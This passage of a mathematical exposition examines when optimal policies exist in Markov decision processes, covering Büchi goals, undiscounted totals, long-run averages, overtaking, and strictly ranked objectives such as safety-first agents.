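Some goals require the agent to reach a target infinitely often, as when a server must keep answering requests. Computer scientists call these Büchi goals. A Büchi goal combines infinitely many eventuality goals: visit the target at least once, at least twice, and so on. Each of these eventuality goals is an open set of histories, but their intersection is usually neither open nor closed.

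In finite MDPs, Büchi goals have optimal memoryless policies, as single-visit goals do. In countable MDPs, even near-optimal policies can need memory. The go-or-wait example shows this if a successful "go" counts as a visit to the target and returns the agent to state 1. Failure is still permanent, and the agent now has to succeed infinitely often. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) uses an example of almost exactly this form.

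A memoryless policy that always goes in state 10 fails with probability 1/1,024 in each round. It has about an even chance of surviving 710 rounds and no chance of surviving forever, so its value is 0. The agent has to wait longer in each round than in the one before. If it goes in state 8 in the first round, state 9 in the second, state 10 in the third and so on, its total risk is at most

2^(-8) + 2^(-9) + 2^(-10) + ... = 2^(-7),

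or less than 1%. Kiefer and colleagues note that every policy with finite memory has value 0 in their example, even if it randomises.

A step counter, which records how many steps have passed, is all the memory the agent needs. Under the policy just described, the first round takes 8 steps, the second 9 and the third 10. So if the agent hasn't failed, the second round starts at step 9 and the third at step 18, and the agent can work out the current round from the step and the state.

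Too much caution can also be a mistake. In another example from the same paper, the agent repeatedly chooses a level i, where it visits the target with probability 2^(-i), fails permanently with probability 3^(-i), and otherwise chooses again. If it tries each level once, its expected number of visits is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so it can't visit infinitely often. It should instead make 2^i attempts at level i before moving up. Each level then contributes about one expected visit if the agent survives, while the risk of failure at level i is at most (2/3)^i. These risks have a finite sum, and an agent that starts at level 15 keeps its total risk below 1%.

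In 1979 Theodore Hill asked whether a step counter is always enough for an epsilon-optimal policy. He had proved that it is enough if the agent has a choice in only finitely many states. Forty years later, Kiefer and colleagues showed that a step counter is not enough in general, but that a step counter plus one bit of memory is. Their results for Büchi goals, along with earlier ones, are as follows.

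| Kind of MDP | No memory | One bit | Any finite memory | Step counter | Step counter and one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Choices in only finitely many states | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| No state can recur | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Any countable MDP | no | no | no | no | yes |

A "yes" means this kind of memory is enough for an epsilon-optimal policy in every MDP of that kind, for every margin, and a "no" means it isn't enough in at least one. The step counter needs unbounded memory, but it records only the time, so two agents with very different histories can have the same reading.

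In the example that Kiefer and colleagues used to answer Hill's question, the agent passes through an endless series of regions and enters the main part of region n with probability 1/n. There it gets repeated opportunities to visit the target, each with a risk of permanent failure. If it takes every opportunity, it fails with probability 1, but if it takes none, it never visits the target. The agent should take opportunities until it has visited the target once in the current region, then avoid all risk until the next region. It uses the extra bit to remember whether it has made that visit. If it also avoids risk throughout the first k regions, it can bring its probability of visiting the target infinitely often as close to 1 as it likes by choosing a large enough k.

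To do this, the agent has to remember whether it has already visited the target in this region. It can't tell from its current state, because it can arrive in the same state with or without a visit. Counting steps doesn't help either, because Kiefer and colleagues lengthen some of the paths so that the agent can reach each state at only one step. The current state therefore already determines the step count.

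They prove that no policy without the bit works. For a memoryless policy, let t_n be the probability that an agent that has entered the main part of region n visits the target there without failing, and let d_n be the probability that it fails there. The agent has a chance of infinitely many visits only if the sum of t_n/n is infinite, and a chance of surviving only if the sum of d_n/n is finite. But every memoryless policy has d_n ≥ 0.008 × t_n in every region, so if the first sum is infinite, the second is too. Every such policy therefore has value 0, although the optimal value is 1.

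The proof that one bit and a step counter are always enough follows the same plan. Including the time in the description of each state ensures that no state can recur. With high probability, the agent then moves further and further from its starting point, so we can divide the states into regions by distance. In each region the agent may take actions that lower the optimal value of its state, but the permitted losses shrink from region to region so that their total stays within epsilon. The bit records whether the agent has visited the target in the current region. After a visit, the agent heads for the next region. It doesn't have to reset the bit on arrival, because a 1 means "not yet visited" in odd-numbered regions and "visited" in even-numbered ones.

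Kiefer and colleagues (2017) prove that if a Büchi goal has an optimal policy from some starting state, it also has a memoryless one. So an agent needs memory to come close to the optimal value only when no policy reaches that value.

The same amount of memory is enough for several broader classes of goals. One is the class of parity goals, in which each state has one of finitely many numbers and a history succeeds if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. An example is visiting one set of states infinitely often and another only finitely often. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2020) show in *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* that a step counter and one bit are enough however many numbers there are, so the agent needs no extra bits to remember which even number it is aiming for. Mayr and Munday extend the result for Büchi goals to the goal of having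 rewards that keep returning to, or at least approaching, some minimum level.

It also holds against an opponent who chooses at the same time as the agent, as Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024) prove in *Strategy Complexity of Büchi and Transience Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games*. In these games, neither a step counter alone nor finite memory alone is enough, even with finitely many states.

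## Undiscounted totals and long-run averages

An agent that doesn't discount can still give each infinite history a single score, either the total of its rewards or their long-run average. The all-or-nothing goals of the last section can be scored as totals. An agent that wants to reach a target gets a single reward of 1 when it arrives, and an agent with a safety goal gets a single penalty of 1 if it violates the goal. With finitely many actions and observations, a safety goal always has an optimal policy, but an eventuality goal, such as reaching a target, may not. Likewise, an optimal policy always exists when the agent can receive only penalties, but may not exist when it can receive only rewards.

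### Adding up costs and adding up rewards

The total reward of a history is the limit of its partial sums, where the nth partial sum is the sum of the first n rewards. If no reward is positive, the partial sums never increase, so the nth one is an upper bound on the total reward of every history with the same first n steps. This bound depends only on those n steps and decreases to the total as n grows. The total reward is therefore upper semicontinuous when no reward is positive.

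If no reward is negative, the nth partial sum is instead a lower bound on the total. The total can be far higher, and an agent that has collected nothing so far may still collect a lot or nothing. The total can therefore drop at the limit of a sequence of histories, as in the button example.

With finitely many actions and observations, an optimal policy therefore exists if there are only costs. Total costs can be unbounded, but the earlier existence proof still works with partial sums as the upper bounds, because the expected partial sums decrease to the expected total, even if that total is minus infinity.

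Dynamic programming is the study of such problems through the optimality equation, which sets the optimal value of a state equal to the best available sum of the reward now and the expected optimal value of the next state. The field calls a problem negative if it has only costs and positive if it has only rewards. Strauch (1966), in *Negative dynamic programming*, proved that in negative problems an agent behaves optimally if it always takes an action that achieves the best sum in the optimality equation. With finitely many actions, there always is such an action. (The last section's disaster example, in which the agent names a number in each round, is a negative problem with infinitely many actions, and it has no optimal policy.)

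To see why the rule fails in positive problems, write V* for the optimal value. If the agent follows the rule for n steps, then

V*(first state) = (expected nth partial sum) + (expected V* of the state after n steps).

With costs, the last term is zero or negative, so the expected partial sum never falls below V*(first state), and neither does the expected total. With rewards, the last term is what the agent could still collect, and the agent gets the full optimal value only if this term shrinks to zero. In the button example, it stays at 1 as long as the agent waits. Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, uses the same example, with a reward of 1 - 1/i for stopping in state i, and credits it to Strauch.

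David Blackwell proved a different test for optimality in positive problems. A policy is optimal if the agent can't gain, in any state, by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. If one deviation never helps, neither do n in a row, so following a rival policy for n steps and then returning to the original earns no more than following the original throughout. The rival's first n steps alone also earn no more than the original policy's total, because rewards are never negative. Letting n grow shows that the rival's total is no higher.

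Ross applies the test to a gambler who wants to place as many bets as possible before going broke. A gambler with i dollars can stake any whole number of them at even odds and wins each bet with a probability p below 1/2. One-dollar stakes give an expected i/(1 - 2p) bets, which is 50 for a gambler with 10 dollars and p = 0.4. Staking k dollars once adds one bet but loses k(1 - 2p) dollars on average, enough for an expected k bets at one dollar each. No single deviation raises the expected number of bets, so one-dollar stakes are optimal, although the gambler's fortune and playing time have no upper limit.

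This test fails for costs. In Ross's counterexample, an agent can leave a state at a cost of 1 or stay at no cost. A policy of leaving at once has a total cost of 1, and staying for one step or a million steps before leaving doesn't reduce it. The total falls to 0 only if the agent stays forever.

| | Only costs | Only rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Can the total drop at the limit of a sequence of histories? | no | yes |
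| With finitely many actions, is there always an optimal policy? | yes | no |
| Is it optimal to follow the optimality equation? | yes | not always |
| Is a policy optimal if no single deviation improves it? | not always | yes |

### Double or nothing

Blackwell's 1967 paper on positive problems contains another example in which no policy reaches the supremum, which Peerzada (2024) works through in *Positive Dynamic Programming*. In state n the agent can cash in for 2^n - 1 dollars or try to climb. Climbing leads to state n + 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the game with nothing. Blackwell pays the winnings out one dollar at a time, which keeps each reward small. Starting from state 1, a plan to cash in after k successful climbs collects 2^(k+1) - 1 dollars with probability 1/2^k, so its expected value is 2 - 1/2^k. For k = 0, 1 and 2, this gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The values approach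 2 as k grows, but an agent that always climbs has probability 1 of ending with nothing.

The optimal value from state n is 2^n. A deterministic stationary policy that cashes in at some state falls a full dollar short of the optimal value from that state, and one that never cashes in gets nothing. Every such policy is therefore at least a dollar short from some state.

A dollar soon becomes trivial relative to what is at stake. If the agent climbs until state 7 and cashes in at that state or any later one, it gets at least 99% of the optimal value from every state. More generally, Ornstein proved that in a positive problem with countably many states and finite optimal values, for any chosen percentage, some stationary policy comes within that percentage of the optimal value from every state at once.

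Randomising can make the one-dollar shortfall arbitrarily small. If the agent cashes in with probability c > 0 in every state, its value from state n is 2^n - 2c/(1 + c). With c = 0.01, the shortfall is about 2 cents in every state, but with c = 0 the agent never cashes in and gets nothing.

Blackwell showed that if there are countably many states and an optimal policy exists, some stationary policy is optimal. *On Stationary Policies* (Orkin, 1974) extends this result to uncountably many states. If an optimal policy exists in that case, then for any probability distribution over starting states, some stationary policy is optimal from all of them except a set with probability zero.

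With finitely many states and actions, some deterministic stationary policy maximises the expected total reward if, under each policy, either the expected sum of the gains or the expected sum of the losses is finite. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2005) reviews this standard condition, which also ensures that every policy has a value, possibly infinite. Without it, there may be no total to maximise. For example, if the rewards run +1, -1, +1, -1 and so on, the partial sums alternate between 1 and 0. The condition is stricter than necessary, since rewards of +2, -1, +2, -1 and so on also violate it, but their total is infinite.

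### Eating a cake slowly

Economists know from the cake-eating problem, which David Gale discussed in 1967, that positive problems can lack an optimal policy. An agent has one cake, which neither grows nor spoils, and infinitely many periods in which to eat it. Eating an amount x in one period gives a utility of x/(1 + x), and the agent wants to maximize its total undiscounted utility.

Under this utility function, dividing the cake into smaller portions gives a higher total utility. Eating the whole cake at once gives 1/2. If the agent divides it equally over N periods, each slice is 1/N and gives a utility of 1/(N + 1), so the total is N/(N + 1). Ten periods give 0.909, and a hundred give 0.990. Equal shares over N periods are worth the same as pressing the button at step N + 1.

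Every plan has a total utility below 1, because a slice of size x > 0 gives a utility of less than x and the slices add up to at most 1. As N grows, the size of each slice approaches 0, and the plans converge to never eating, which has a total utility of 0.

We can also show without calculating totals that no plan is optimal. If two periods have unequal slices, moving a little cake from the larger to the smaller raises the total, because utility rises more slowly as a slice gets larger. An optimal plan would therefore have equal slices in every period. But infinitely many equal slices either require more than one cake or are all of size zero, and eating nothing is the worst plan.

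No optimal plan exists because total utility drops at the limit, and the utility function makes plans better as they approach that limit. The infinite choice of slice sizes isn't the cause, since sizes lie between 0 and 1 and every sequence of plans has a subsequence that converges in each period. If the utility of a slice of size x were x, the total would still drop from 1 to 0 at the limit, but any plan that finishes the cake would be optimal. If it were x², eating the whole cake in a single period would be optimal.

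Discounting solves the problem here. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan finishes the cake in six periods, starting with about a third of it and ending with a slice of less than 2%. Many economists have objected to discounting in such models because, if the periods are generations, it favours the earlier ones.

### Long-run averages

Infinite totals are a poor basis for choosing between policies. An agent that gets a reward of 1 per step and an agent that gets 2 per step both have an infinite total, and *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that infinite values can't be compared. Average reward per step does distinguish these two agents.

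The average after n steps is the nth partial sum divided by n, but it may not converge. Suppose an agent gets 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on, doubling the length of each block. Its running average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and about 2/3. The lower average, or limit inferior, is the lowest level that the running average keeps returning to or approaching, which here is 1/3. The upper average is the highest such level, which here is 2/3.

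When rewards are random, it also matters whether we average over time before or after taking expectations. If a fair coin decides between this stream of rewards and the same stream with 0s and 1s swapped, every history has an upper average of 2/3. But the expected reward is 1/2 at every step, so the average of the expected rewards is 1/2. Mayr and Munday give a similar example for the highest reward that keeps recurring.

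Averages are about as far from continuous as a utility function can be, because they do not depend on any finite beginning of a history. If the agent can always switch to collecting 1 forever, the n-step ceiling of every history is 1 for every n, even if the history's own average is 0. The existence theorem for upper semicontinuous utility functions therefore does not apply.

An optimal policy still exists in finite MDPs. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) sets out the standard argument: every finite MDP has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, and this policy also has the best long-run average. Flesch and colleagues describe a stronger result, which Abraham Neyman published in 2023. There are many ways to assign a long-run value to reward streams whose averages don't converge. Neyman showed that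 a single stationary policy is optimal for every such value that is linear in the rewards and lies between the lower and upper averages.

With infinitely many states, there may be no optimal policy. In the problem from Puterman's textbook, an agent in state i either collects 1 - 1/i or moves up to state i + 1 and collects nothing. If we add the rule that an agent that collects once must stay in that state forever, the only choice is when to stop moving up, as in the button example. Stopping in state i gives an average of 1 - 1/i, and never stopping gives 0. The optimal value is 1, but no policy reaches it, even with memory or randomness.

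Without the lock, the agent can reach an average of 1 by collecting i times in state i before climbing. It earns a net reward of i - 1 over the i + 1 steps it spends on level i, so its average after finishing level m is (m - 1)/(m + 3). That is 0.69 after 10 levels, 0.96 after 100 and 0.996 after 1,000. This policy isn't stationary, but a randomised stationary policy also reaches an average of 1. If the agent climbs from state i with probability 1/(i + 1), it collects i times on average before climbing, and the effect of random variation on its long-run average becomes negligible as it completes more levels.

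*Countable state Markovian decision processes under the Doeblin conditions* looks for average-optimal policies under the Doeblin condition, which excludes endless climbing. The condition requires each stationary policy to have a finite set of states that the process enters from any starting state within a fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed probability. An agent that always climbs violates the condition, because it eventually leaves every finite set for good.

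### Comparing partial sums

Averages ignore anything that happens only finitely often. An agent that collects nothing for its first million steps and then 1 per step forever has the same average as one that collects 1 per step from the start. Economists and operations researchers therefore also compare plans by overtaking. In the simplest version, one plan is at least as good as another if its partial sum is at least as large from some step onwards, and it overtakes the other if its partial sum is strictly larger from some step onwards. If chance is involved, the comparison uses expected partial sums.

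The overtaking criterion can rank policies that have the same long-run average. In the climbing problem without the lock, suppose one agent collects i times in state i and another collects 2i times. Both averages approach 1. Compared with collecting 1 at every step, the first agent loses 2 per level and the second loses 3, but the second spends about twice as long on each level. After 10,000 steps their losses are about 279 and 297, and the gap keeps growing, so the first agent, which climbs sooner, overtakes the second.

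The criterion also gives a clear answer in the three-state problem of Flesch and colleagues, where the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 at the next step. Always taking the reward now is best, because its partial sum is never lower than any other plan's. Neyman's long-run values are consistent with this comparison, because he requires that if one stream's partial sums are at least as large as another's at every step, its value is at least as high. He calls this the time value of money principle. The weights that Flesch and colleagues use violate it, since they give "always now" a value of only 1/2 and some other plans nearly 1.

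Some plans can't be ranked by overtaking. Suppose one plan's rewards repeat 1, 0, 0, 1 and another's repeat 0, 1, 1, 0. The difference between their partial sums then repeats 1, 0, -1, 0. Each plan is ahead infinitely often, so neither is at least as good as the other. An agent choosing between these two plans has no best plan, although neither plan is overtaken by the other.

The overtaking criterion still gives no optimal policy in the button and cake examples. If two plans have finite totals, the one with the higher total is ahead from some step onwards, so the criterion ranks them by total. Pressing at step t + 1 overtakes pressing at step t, and sharing the cake over N + 1 periods overtakes sharing it over N.

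It doesn't help with the locked climbing problem either, where totals are infinite. An agent that settles in state 11 instead of state 10 starts collecting rewards one step later and falls 0.9 behind. It then gains 1/110 per step, draws level at step 109 and stays ahead. Settling in state 101 instead of state 100 gives a higher total only after step 10,099. Settling one state later always gives a higher total eventually, but the wait gets longer with each state.

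### Unbounded payoffs and random stopping

Randomising can make the expected total infinite when rewards are unbounded, as in the earlier version of the button example where pressing at step t gives a reward of t. Ross gives a similar example. An agent in state n either moves to state n + 1 with no reward or stops and collects 1 per step for the next n steps. A deterministic plan to stop in state n earns a total of n. If the agent stops with the same probability p in every state, its expected total is 1/p, which is finite for every p > 0.

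To get an infinite expected total, the agent has to become less likely to stop as it goes on. Ross's conditions are that the probability of still waiting in state n goes to zero as n grows, but so slowly that the sum of these probabilities is infinite. Stopping in state n with probability 1/(n + 1) meets both conditions. The agent then reaches state n without stopping with probability 1/n, and the expected total is

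1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... = ∞.

The agent is certain to stop eventually. Half the time it stops in state 1 and collects 1, and it has only a 1% chance of collecting 100 or more.

This policy is formally optimal, because no expected total exceeds infinity. But the agent can still improve on it. If it tosses the same coins and always stops one state later than this policy would, it collects exactly 1 more in every possible outcome. It could also stop in the state with twice the number and collect twice as much. All these policies have an infinite expected total, so they are equal by that measure.

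Liu and Koenig describe the same problem with losses. An agent tries repeatedly to reach a goal, succeeds half the time on each attempt, and can choose between attempts that cost 1 and attempts that cost 2. The lower-cost attempts are better however many the agent needs. Suppose the agent is risk-averse and its disutility doubles with each unit of total cost. If each attempt costs 1, the agent needs exactly t attempts with probability 1/2^t, and its disutility is then 2^t. Each possible value of t therefore adds 1 to the expected disutility, which is infinite. The expected disutility is also infinite if each attempt costs 2, so both policies count as optimal even though one costs twice as much for the same number of attempts.

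Partial sums show a difference between policies in Ross's example that expected totals hide. After many steps, the policy that stops one state later has an expected partial sum almost 1 higher than the original policy's, because both have probably finished collecting by then, so it overtakes the original. But the agent can delay any policy that has some chance of stopping by one more state in the same way, and a policy that never stops collects nothing. No policy is therefore optimal under the overtaking criterion, although many are optimal by expected total, including some that are plainly worse than others.

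## Strictly ranked objectives

A robot in a burning building might have two objectives: to save as many lives as possible and to use as little energy as possible. If lives always come first, energy matters only between plans that save equally many lives. Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, give this as an example of a lexicographic objective, a ranked list in which a lower objective counts only between policies that tie on all higher ones. (The name refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.)

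Each policy now has a list of values, one for each objective, and we compare lists starting with the highest-ranked objective. A policy with values (0.9, 0) is better than one with values (0.899, 1,000,000). A policy is optimal if no other policy has a better list.

An agent with a strictly ranked list of objectives may have no optimal policy, even if each objective has one on its own. Such preferences, called lexicographic, violate a continuity axiom of expected utility theory, but this violation alone does not prevent an optimal policy from existing. The axiom concerns a different kind of continuity from the one relevant to whether an optimal policy exists.

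### Two kinds of continuity

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them is better.
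- Continuity: if q lies between p and r in the agent's ranking, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

An agent that satisfies all four ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single utility function.

Suppose an agent wants above all to avoid a disaster, and after that to have more money. It prefers $10 to $5, and $5 to the disaster. A lottery pays $10 with probability α and otherwise leads to the disaster. The agent prefers this lottery to a sure $5 only if α is 1. Even when α is 0.999999, it prefers the $5, because the lottery carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. No value of α makes the agent indifferent between the two, so its preferences violate the continuity axiom.

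In 1954 Melvin Hausner worked out how the theorem changes without this axiom. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that an agent satisfying the other three axioms has a list of utility functions and compares expected utilities lexicographically. The list isn't unique, because the agent's preferences stay the same if we multiply any function by a positive constant, add a constant to it, or add any multiple of a higher-ranked function to a lower-ranked one. This last change preserves them because the lower-ranked function matters only when lotteries tie on the higher-ranked one.

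In the disaster example, the agent's preferences jump as a probability changes, even though there are only three outcomes and no time passes. The agent in the button example maximises the expected value of a single utility function, so it satisfies all four axioms, but its utility jumps between histories that agree for a long time. The existence theorem for optimal policies is about this second kind of jump.

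### Jumps in probability alone

We can first exclude infinite histories to see whether jumps in probability can remove the optimal policy. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) consider agents with finitely many actions, observations and steps. They call a policy optimal only if it is best after every finite history that can occur. They prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists if the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency, which is half of the independence axiom, means that if lottery B is at least as good as lottery A, it remains so when we mix both with the same third lottery.

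The agent can find this policy by working backwards. At the last step, it has finitely many actions after each history and picks the best. One step earlier, each action leads to a lottery over histories for which the agent has already chosen the best continuation. By consistency, replacing each continuation with a better one can't make the lottery worse, so the agent again only has to pick the best of finitely many actions. The argument does not use the continuity axiom. A two-level ranked list satisfies all the conditions, and Colaço Carr and colleagues give one as an example.

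They also show that completeness and transitivity aren't enough to guarantee an optimal policy. In their counterexample, the agent likes an action if the history is sure to begin in a particular way, and dislikes it otherwise. At the start, the agent can't be sure of that beginning, so its best plan never uses the action. But if the history begins that way, the agent comes to prefer using it. There is a best plan at each moment, but no single policy is best at both. This agent violates independence, and it has no optimal policy because its earlier and later preferences conflict, not because its policies can be improved endlessly.

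Discounting allows a similar result for infinite histories. Shakerinava and colleagues study MDPs in which each step produces an event e, and the utility of a history that begins with e and continues as τ is

u(eτ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

Here u and r are lists with one entry for each objective, and the matrix Γ(e) determines how much the rest of the history counts. Its diagonal entries act as discount factors, one for each objective. If the MDP is finite and all these diagonal entries are below 1, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state.

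The proof takes the objectives in order. The agent solves the MDP for the top objective alone and deletes every action that isn't optimal for it. With discounting, every policy that uses only the remaining actions is optimal for the top objective, so the agent can repeat the process on the smaller MDP for each later objective. For some undiscounted objectives, an agent that uses only the remaining actions can still do badly on the top objective.

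### Putting safety first

The main application in Shakerinava and colleagues' paper is an agent that puts safety first. They assume that any risk of disaster makes a lottery worse than every lottery without that risk. The agent then has two utility functions. The higher-ranked one is 0 for a safe history and -1 for a history with a disaster, so its expected value is minus the probability of disaster. The lower-ranked one equals the reward for safe histories and 0 for all others.

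This utility doesn't meet the assumption of their existence theorem, which requires the discount factor for safety to be below 1. A disaster counts as -1 whether it happens at step 1 or step 1,000, so that factor must be exactly 1. Choosing a different list of utility functions for the same preferences doesn't help, because the changes Hausner's theorem allows don't affect the diagonal of Γ.

An optimal policy still exists if the agent discounts its rewards, but we need a different proof. This follows from a general result that, with finitely many actions and observations, a ranked list of utility functions has a deterministic optimal policy if each function is bounded and upper semicontinuous.

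To prove the rule, let V_1 and V_2 be a policy's values on the top two objectives, and let S_1 be the optimal value of the top one. By the existence theorem for single objectives, some deterministic policy has V_1 = S_1. The theorem's proof also shows that if a sequence of policies converges, the limit policy's value is at least the limit of their values. So if policies with V_1 = S_1 converge to a policy π, then V_1(π) is at least S_1, and it must equal S_1 because S_1 is optimal. The set of best policies for the top objective is therefore closed.

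Now let S_2 be the supremum of V_2 within this set, and take a sequence of policies in the set whose V_2 values approach S_2. By compactness, some subsequence converges. The limit is in the set because the set is closed, and its V_2 value is at least S_2. It is therefore best on the second objective among the policies that are best on the first. The policies in the set that achieve S_2 also form a closed set, so we can repeat the argument for each remaining objective.

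For the safety-first agent, avoiding disaster is a safety goal, so the safety function is upper semicontinuous. The reward function may need to be adjusted to make it upper semicontinuous too. Suppose every step has a reward of -1, with a discount factor of 0.9. A history that is safe forever then has a total reward of -10, while a history with a disaster at step n has a total of 0, because the lower-ranked function is 0 after any disaster. As n grows, the histories with a disaster approach the safe one, and the reward drops from 0 to -10 at the limit. Hausner's theorem lets us add 10 times the safety function to the reward function. Safe histories keep their rewards, and all histories with a disaster now have -10, the lowest reward a safe history can have. This removes the drop without changing the agent's preferences, so the rule applies.

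### A failure with two states

The rule doesn't apply if the top objective is an eventuality goal. In that case, an optimal policy can fail to exist even with only two states. Suppose an agent starts in state A. At each step it can stay there and collect a reward of 1, or move to state B, where it remains forever and collects nothing. Its first priority is to reach B eventually. Its second is to maximize its total reward, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it leaves after collecting n rewards, it is certain to reach B, and its discounted reward is 1 + 0.9 + ... + 0.9^(n-1) = 10(1 - 0.9^n).

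| Rewards collected before leaving | Probability of reaching B | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.513 |
| 50 | 1 | 9.948 |
| 100 | 1 | 9.9997 |
| never leaves | 0 | 10 |

All the policies that leave at a fixed time tie on the first priority, so the agent ranks them by reward. Staying one more step always adds to the reward, so none of them is best. The supremum of the values is (1, 10), and no policy reaches it. Randomising doesn't help, because the reward of any policy that is certain to reach B is an average of numbers below 10. As the leaving time n grows, the policies converge to never leaving, which has values (0, 10) and is the worst policy.

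Each objective has an optimal policy on its own. Leaving at once is optimal for reaching B, and never leaving is optimal for the reward. The reward function is also continuous. But the policies that are certain to reach B don't form a closed set, because never leaving is the limit of such policies but not one of them. The agent has to choose the policy with the highest reward from this set, and there isn't one, because policies in the set can come arbitrarily close to the reward for never leaving but can't attain it.

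If we reverse the ranking, an optimal policy exists. Never leaving is the only way to earn the full reward of 10, so whether a policy reaches B doesn't affect the choice.

Discounting the first priority also produces an optimal policy, but it removes the second priority's influence. Suppose reaching B after n rewards is worth 0.999^n. The existence theorem for discounted lists now applies, and the optimal policy is to leave at once, with no reward. Any delay lowers the value of the first priority, and no amount of reward can make up for that. The same is true for every discount factor below 1.

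### Replacing the ranking with weights

A designer might want to avoid ranked lists by adding the objectives up with weights. This turns the list into a single utility function, which satisfies all four axioms of expected utility theory, including continuity. If w is the weight on reaching B, leaving after n rewards is worth

w + 10 - 10 × 0.9^n,

and never leaving is worth 10. The supremum is w + 10, and again no policy reaches it, whatever positive number w is. With w = 0.001, never leaving is better than leaving early, but any departure after at least 88 rewards is better still, and later departures are always better than earlier ones. So the ranking's violation of the continuity axiom can't be what removes the optimal policy here. The cause is the jump between histories, which remains when we replace the ranking with weights.

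Replacing a ranking with a weighted sum can also change the agent's choice when the ranked objectives do have an optimal policy. Shakerinava and colleagues describe an agent that wants a short path to a target but should keep out of a danger zone. The agent walks around the zone if safety is ranked first, but cuts through part of the zone to save distance if the objectives are combined in a weighted sum.

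Sometimes no choice of weights gives the same optimal policy as a strict ranking. In an MDP by Main and Randour, two objectives have discount factors of 1/2 and 3/4. The agent can stay in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for the first objective, or move at any time to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for the second. If the first objective has strict priority, the agent should stay forever. If the agent moves after r steps, it loses 1/2^(r-1) on the first objective and gains 3 × (3/4)^(r-1) on the second. The loss shrinks faster than the gain as r grows, so however heavily we weight the first objective, the agent does better by moving late enough than by staying forever. With a weight of 1,000 on the first objective and 1 on the second, moving after 16 steps is late enough.

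### Why safety and reaching a target behave differently

In a finite MDP, an agent can handle the top objective by deleting the actions that lower that objective's optimal value. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) proves that for a safety goal, the optimal policies are exactly those that use only the remaining actions. When the goal is to reach a target, every optimal policy uses only these actions, but some policies that do so are not optimal.

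This is the difference between costs and rewards from the last section. A safety goal amounts to a single possible penalty, so an agent that never lowers its optimal value V* achieves it. When the goal is to reach a target, V* can stay at 1 forever even if the agent never gets any closer. In the two-state example, staying at A leaves V* at 1, so the agent deletes neither action. It then stays at A forever because staying is rewarded, and never reaches B.

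Deleting the unsafe actions leaves an ordinary finite MDP in which every policy is as safe as possible. The agent can then optimise many other objectives, including some that aren't upper semicontinuous. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues show this for the long-run average reward, given that the agent stays safe.

An optimal policy can also exist when reaching a target comes first, if the second objective discourages delay. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues consider an agent that wants the highest possible probability of reaching a target (V*) and then the lowest expected number of steps, given that it gets there. They delete the actions that lower V* and multiply the probability of each remaining transition by V* of the new state divided by V* of the old one. In the modified MDP, a policy is optimal for the first objective if and only if it reaches the target with probability 1. Any other policy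 has an infinite expected number of steps, so minimising that number also achieves the first objective.

They tested the method on Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot crosses slippery ice with holes in it. On one grid, a policy from the model-checking program Storm took 345 steps on average to reach the target, while theirs took 34. Both policies had the highest possible probability of reaching it, which was all Storm was set to maximise. On 100 random grids, Storm's policies took at least 10 times as many steps as theirs in 69% of cases and at least 1,000 times as many in 23%. Policies equally likely to reach a target can therefore take very different numbers of steps, even when an optimal policy exists.

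### Lists of things to reach and avoid

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, in finite games where the agent and an opponent take turns, the agent always has a deterministic optimal policy if every objective in its ranked list is to reach a target or to avoid certain states. The policy needs to remember only which targets the agent has reached and which states it has failed to avoid. An MDP is a game without an opponent, so the result also covers finite MDPs.

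Strictly ranked objectives can have the same problem as the two-state example. In one of Chatterjee and colleagues' games, the agent's first priority is to reach a target and its second is to avoid certain states. It can take a gamble that reaches the target with probability 1/2 and avoids the bad states with probability 1/4, or it can go round a loop and gamble later. Going round the loop doesn't lower the value of its position. But if the agent loops forever, it never reaches the target and always avoids the bad states, so its values are (0, 1).

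Here, however, the gamble has values (1/2, 1/4) whether the agent takes it at once or after a million loops, so taking it at once is optimal. Waiting helps in the two-state example because each extra step at A earns a reward that the agent keeps when it leaves. A goal of avoiding bad states offers no such reward, and in a finite game the odds of the gamble don't improve as the agent waits. To keep the agent from looping forever, Chatterjee and colleagues require that, with probability 1, it either reaches a target or arrives at a state where it can no longer reach any target without sacrificing a higher-ranked objective.

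An agent should sometimes pursue a less important goal before a more important one. Suppose an agent at a junction can either visit a less important target and come back, or visit the most important target, where an opponent can hold the agent forever. It should visit the less important target first, so at the junction it has to remember whether it has already done so. The theorem allows for this kind of memory.

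### Repeated visits and long-run averages

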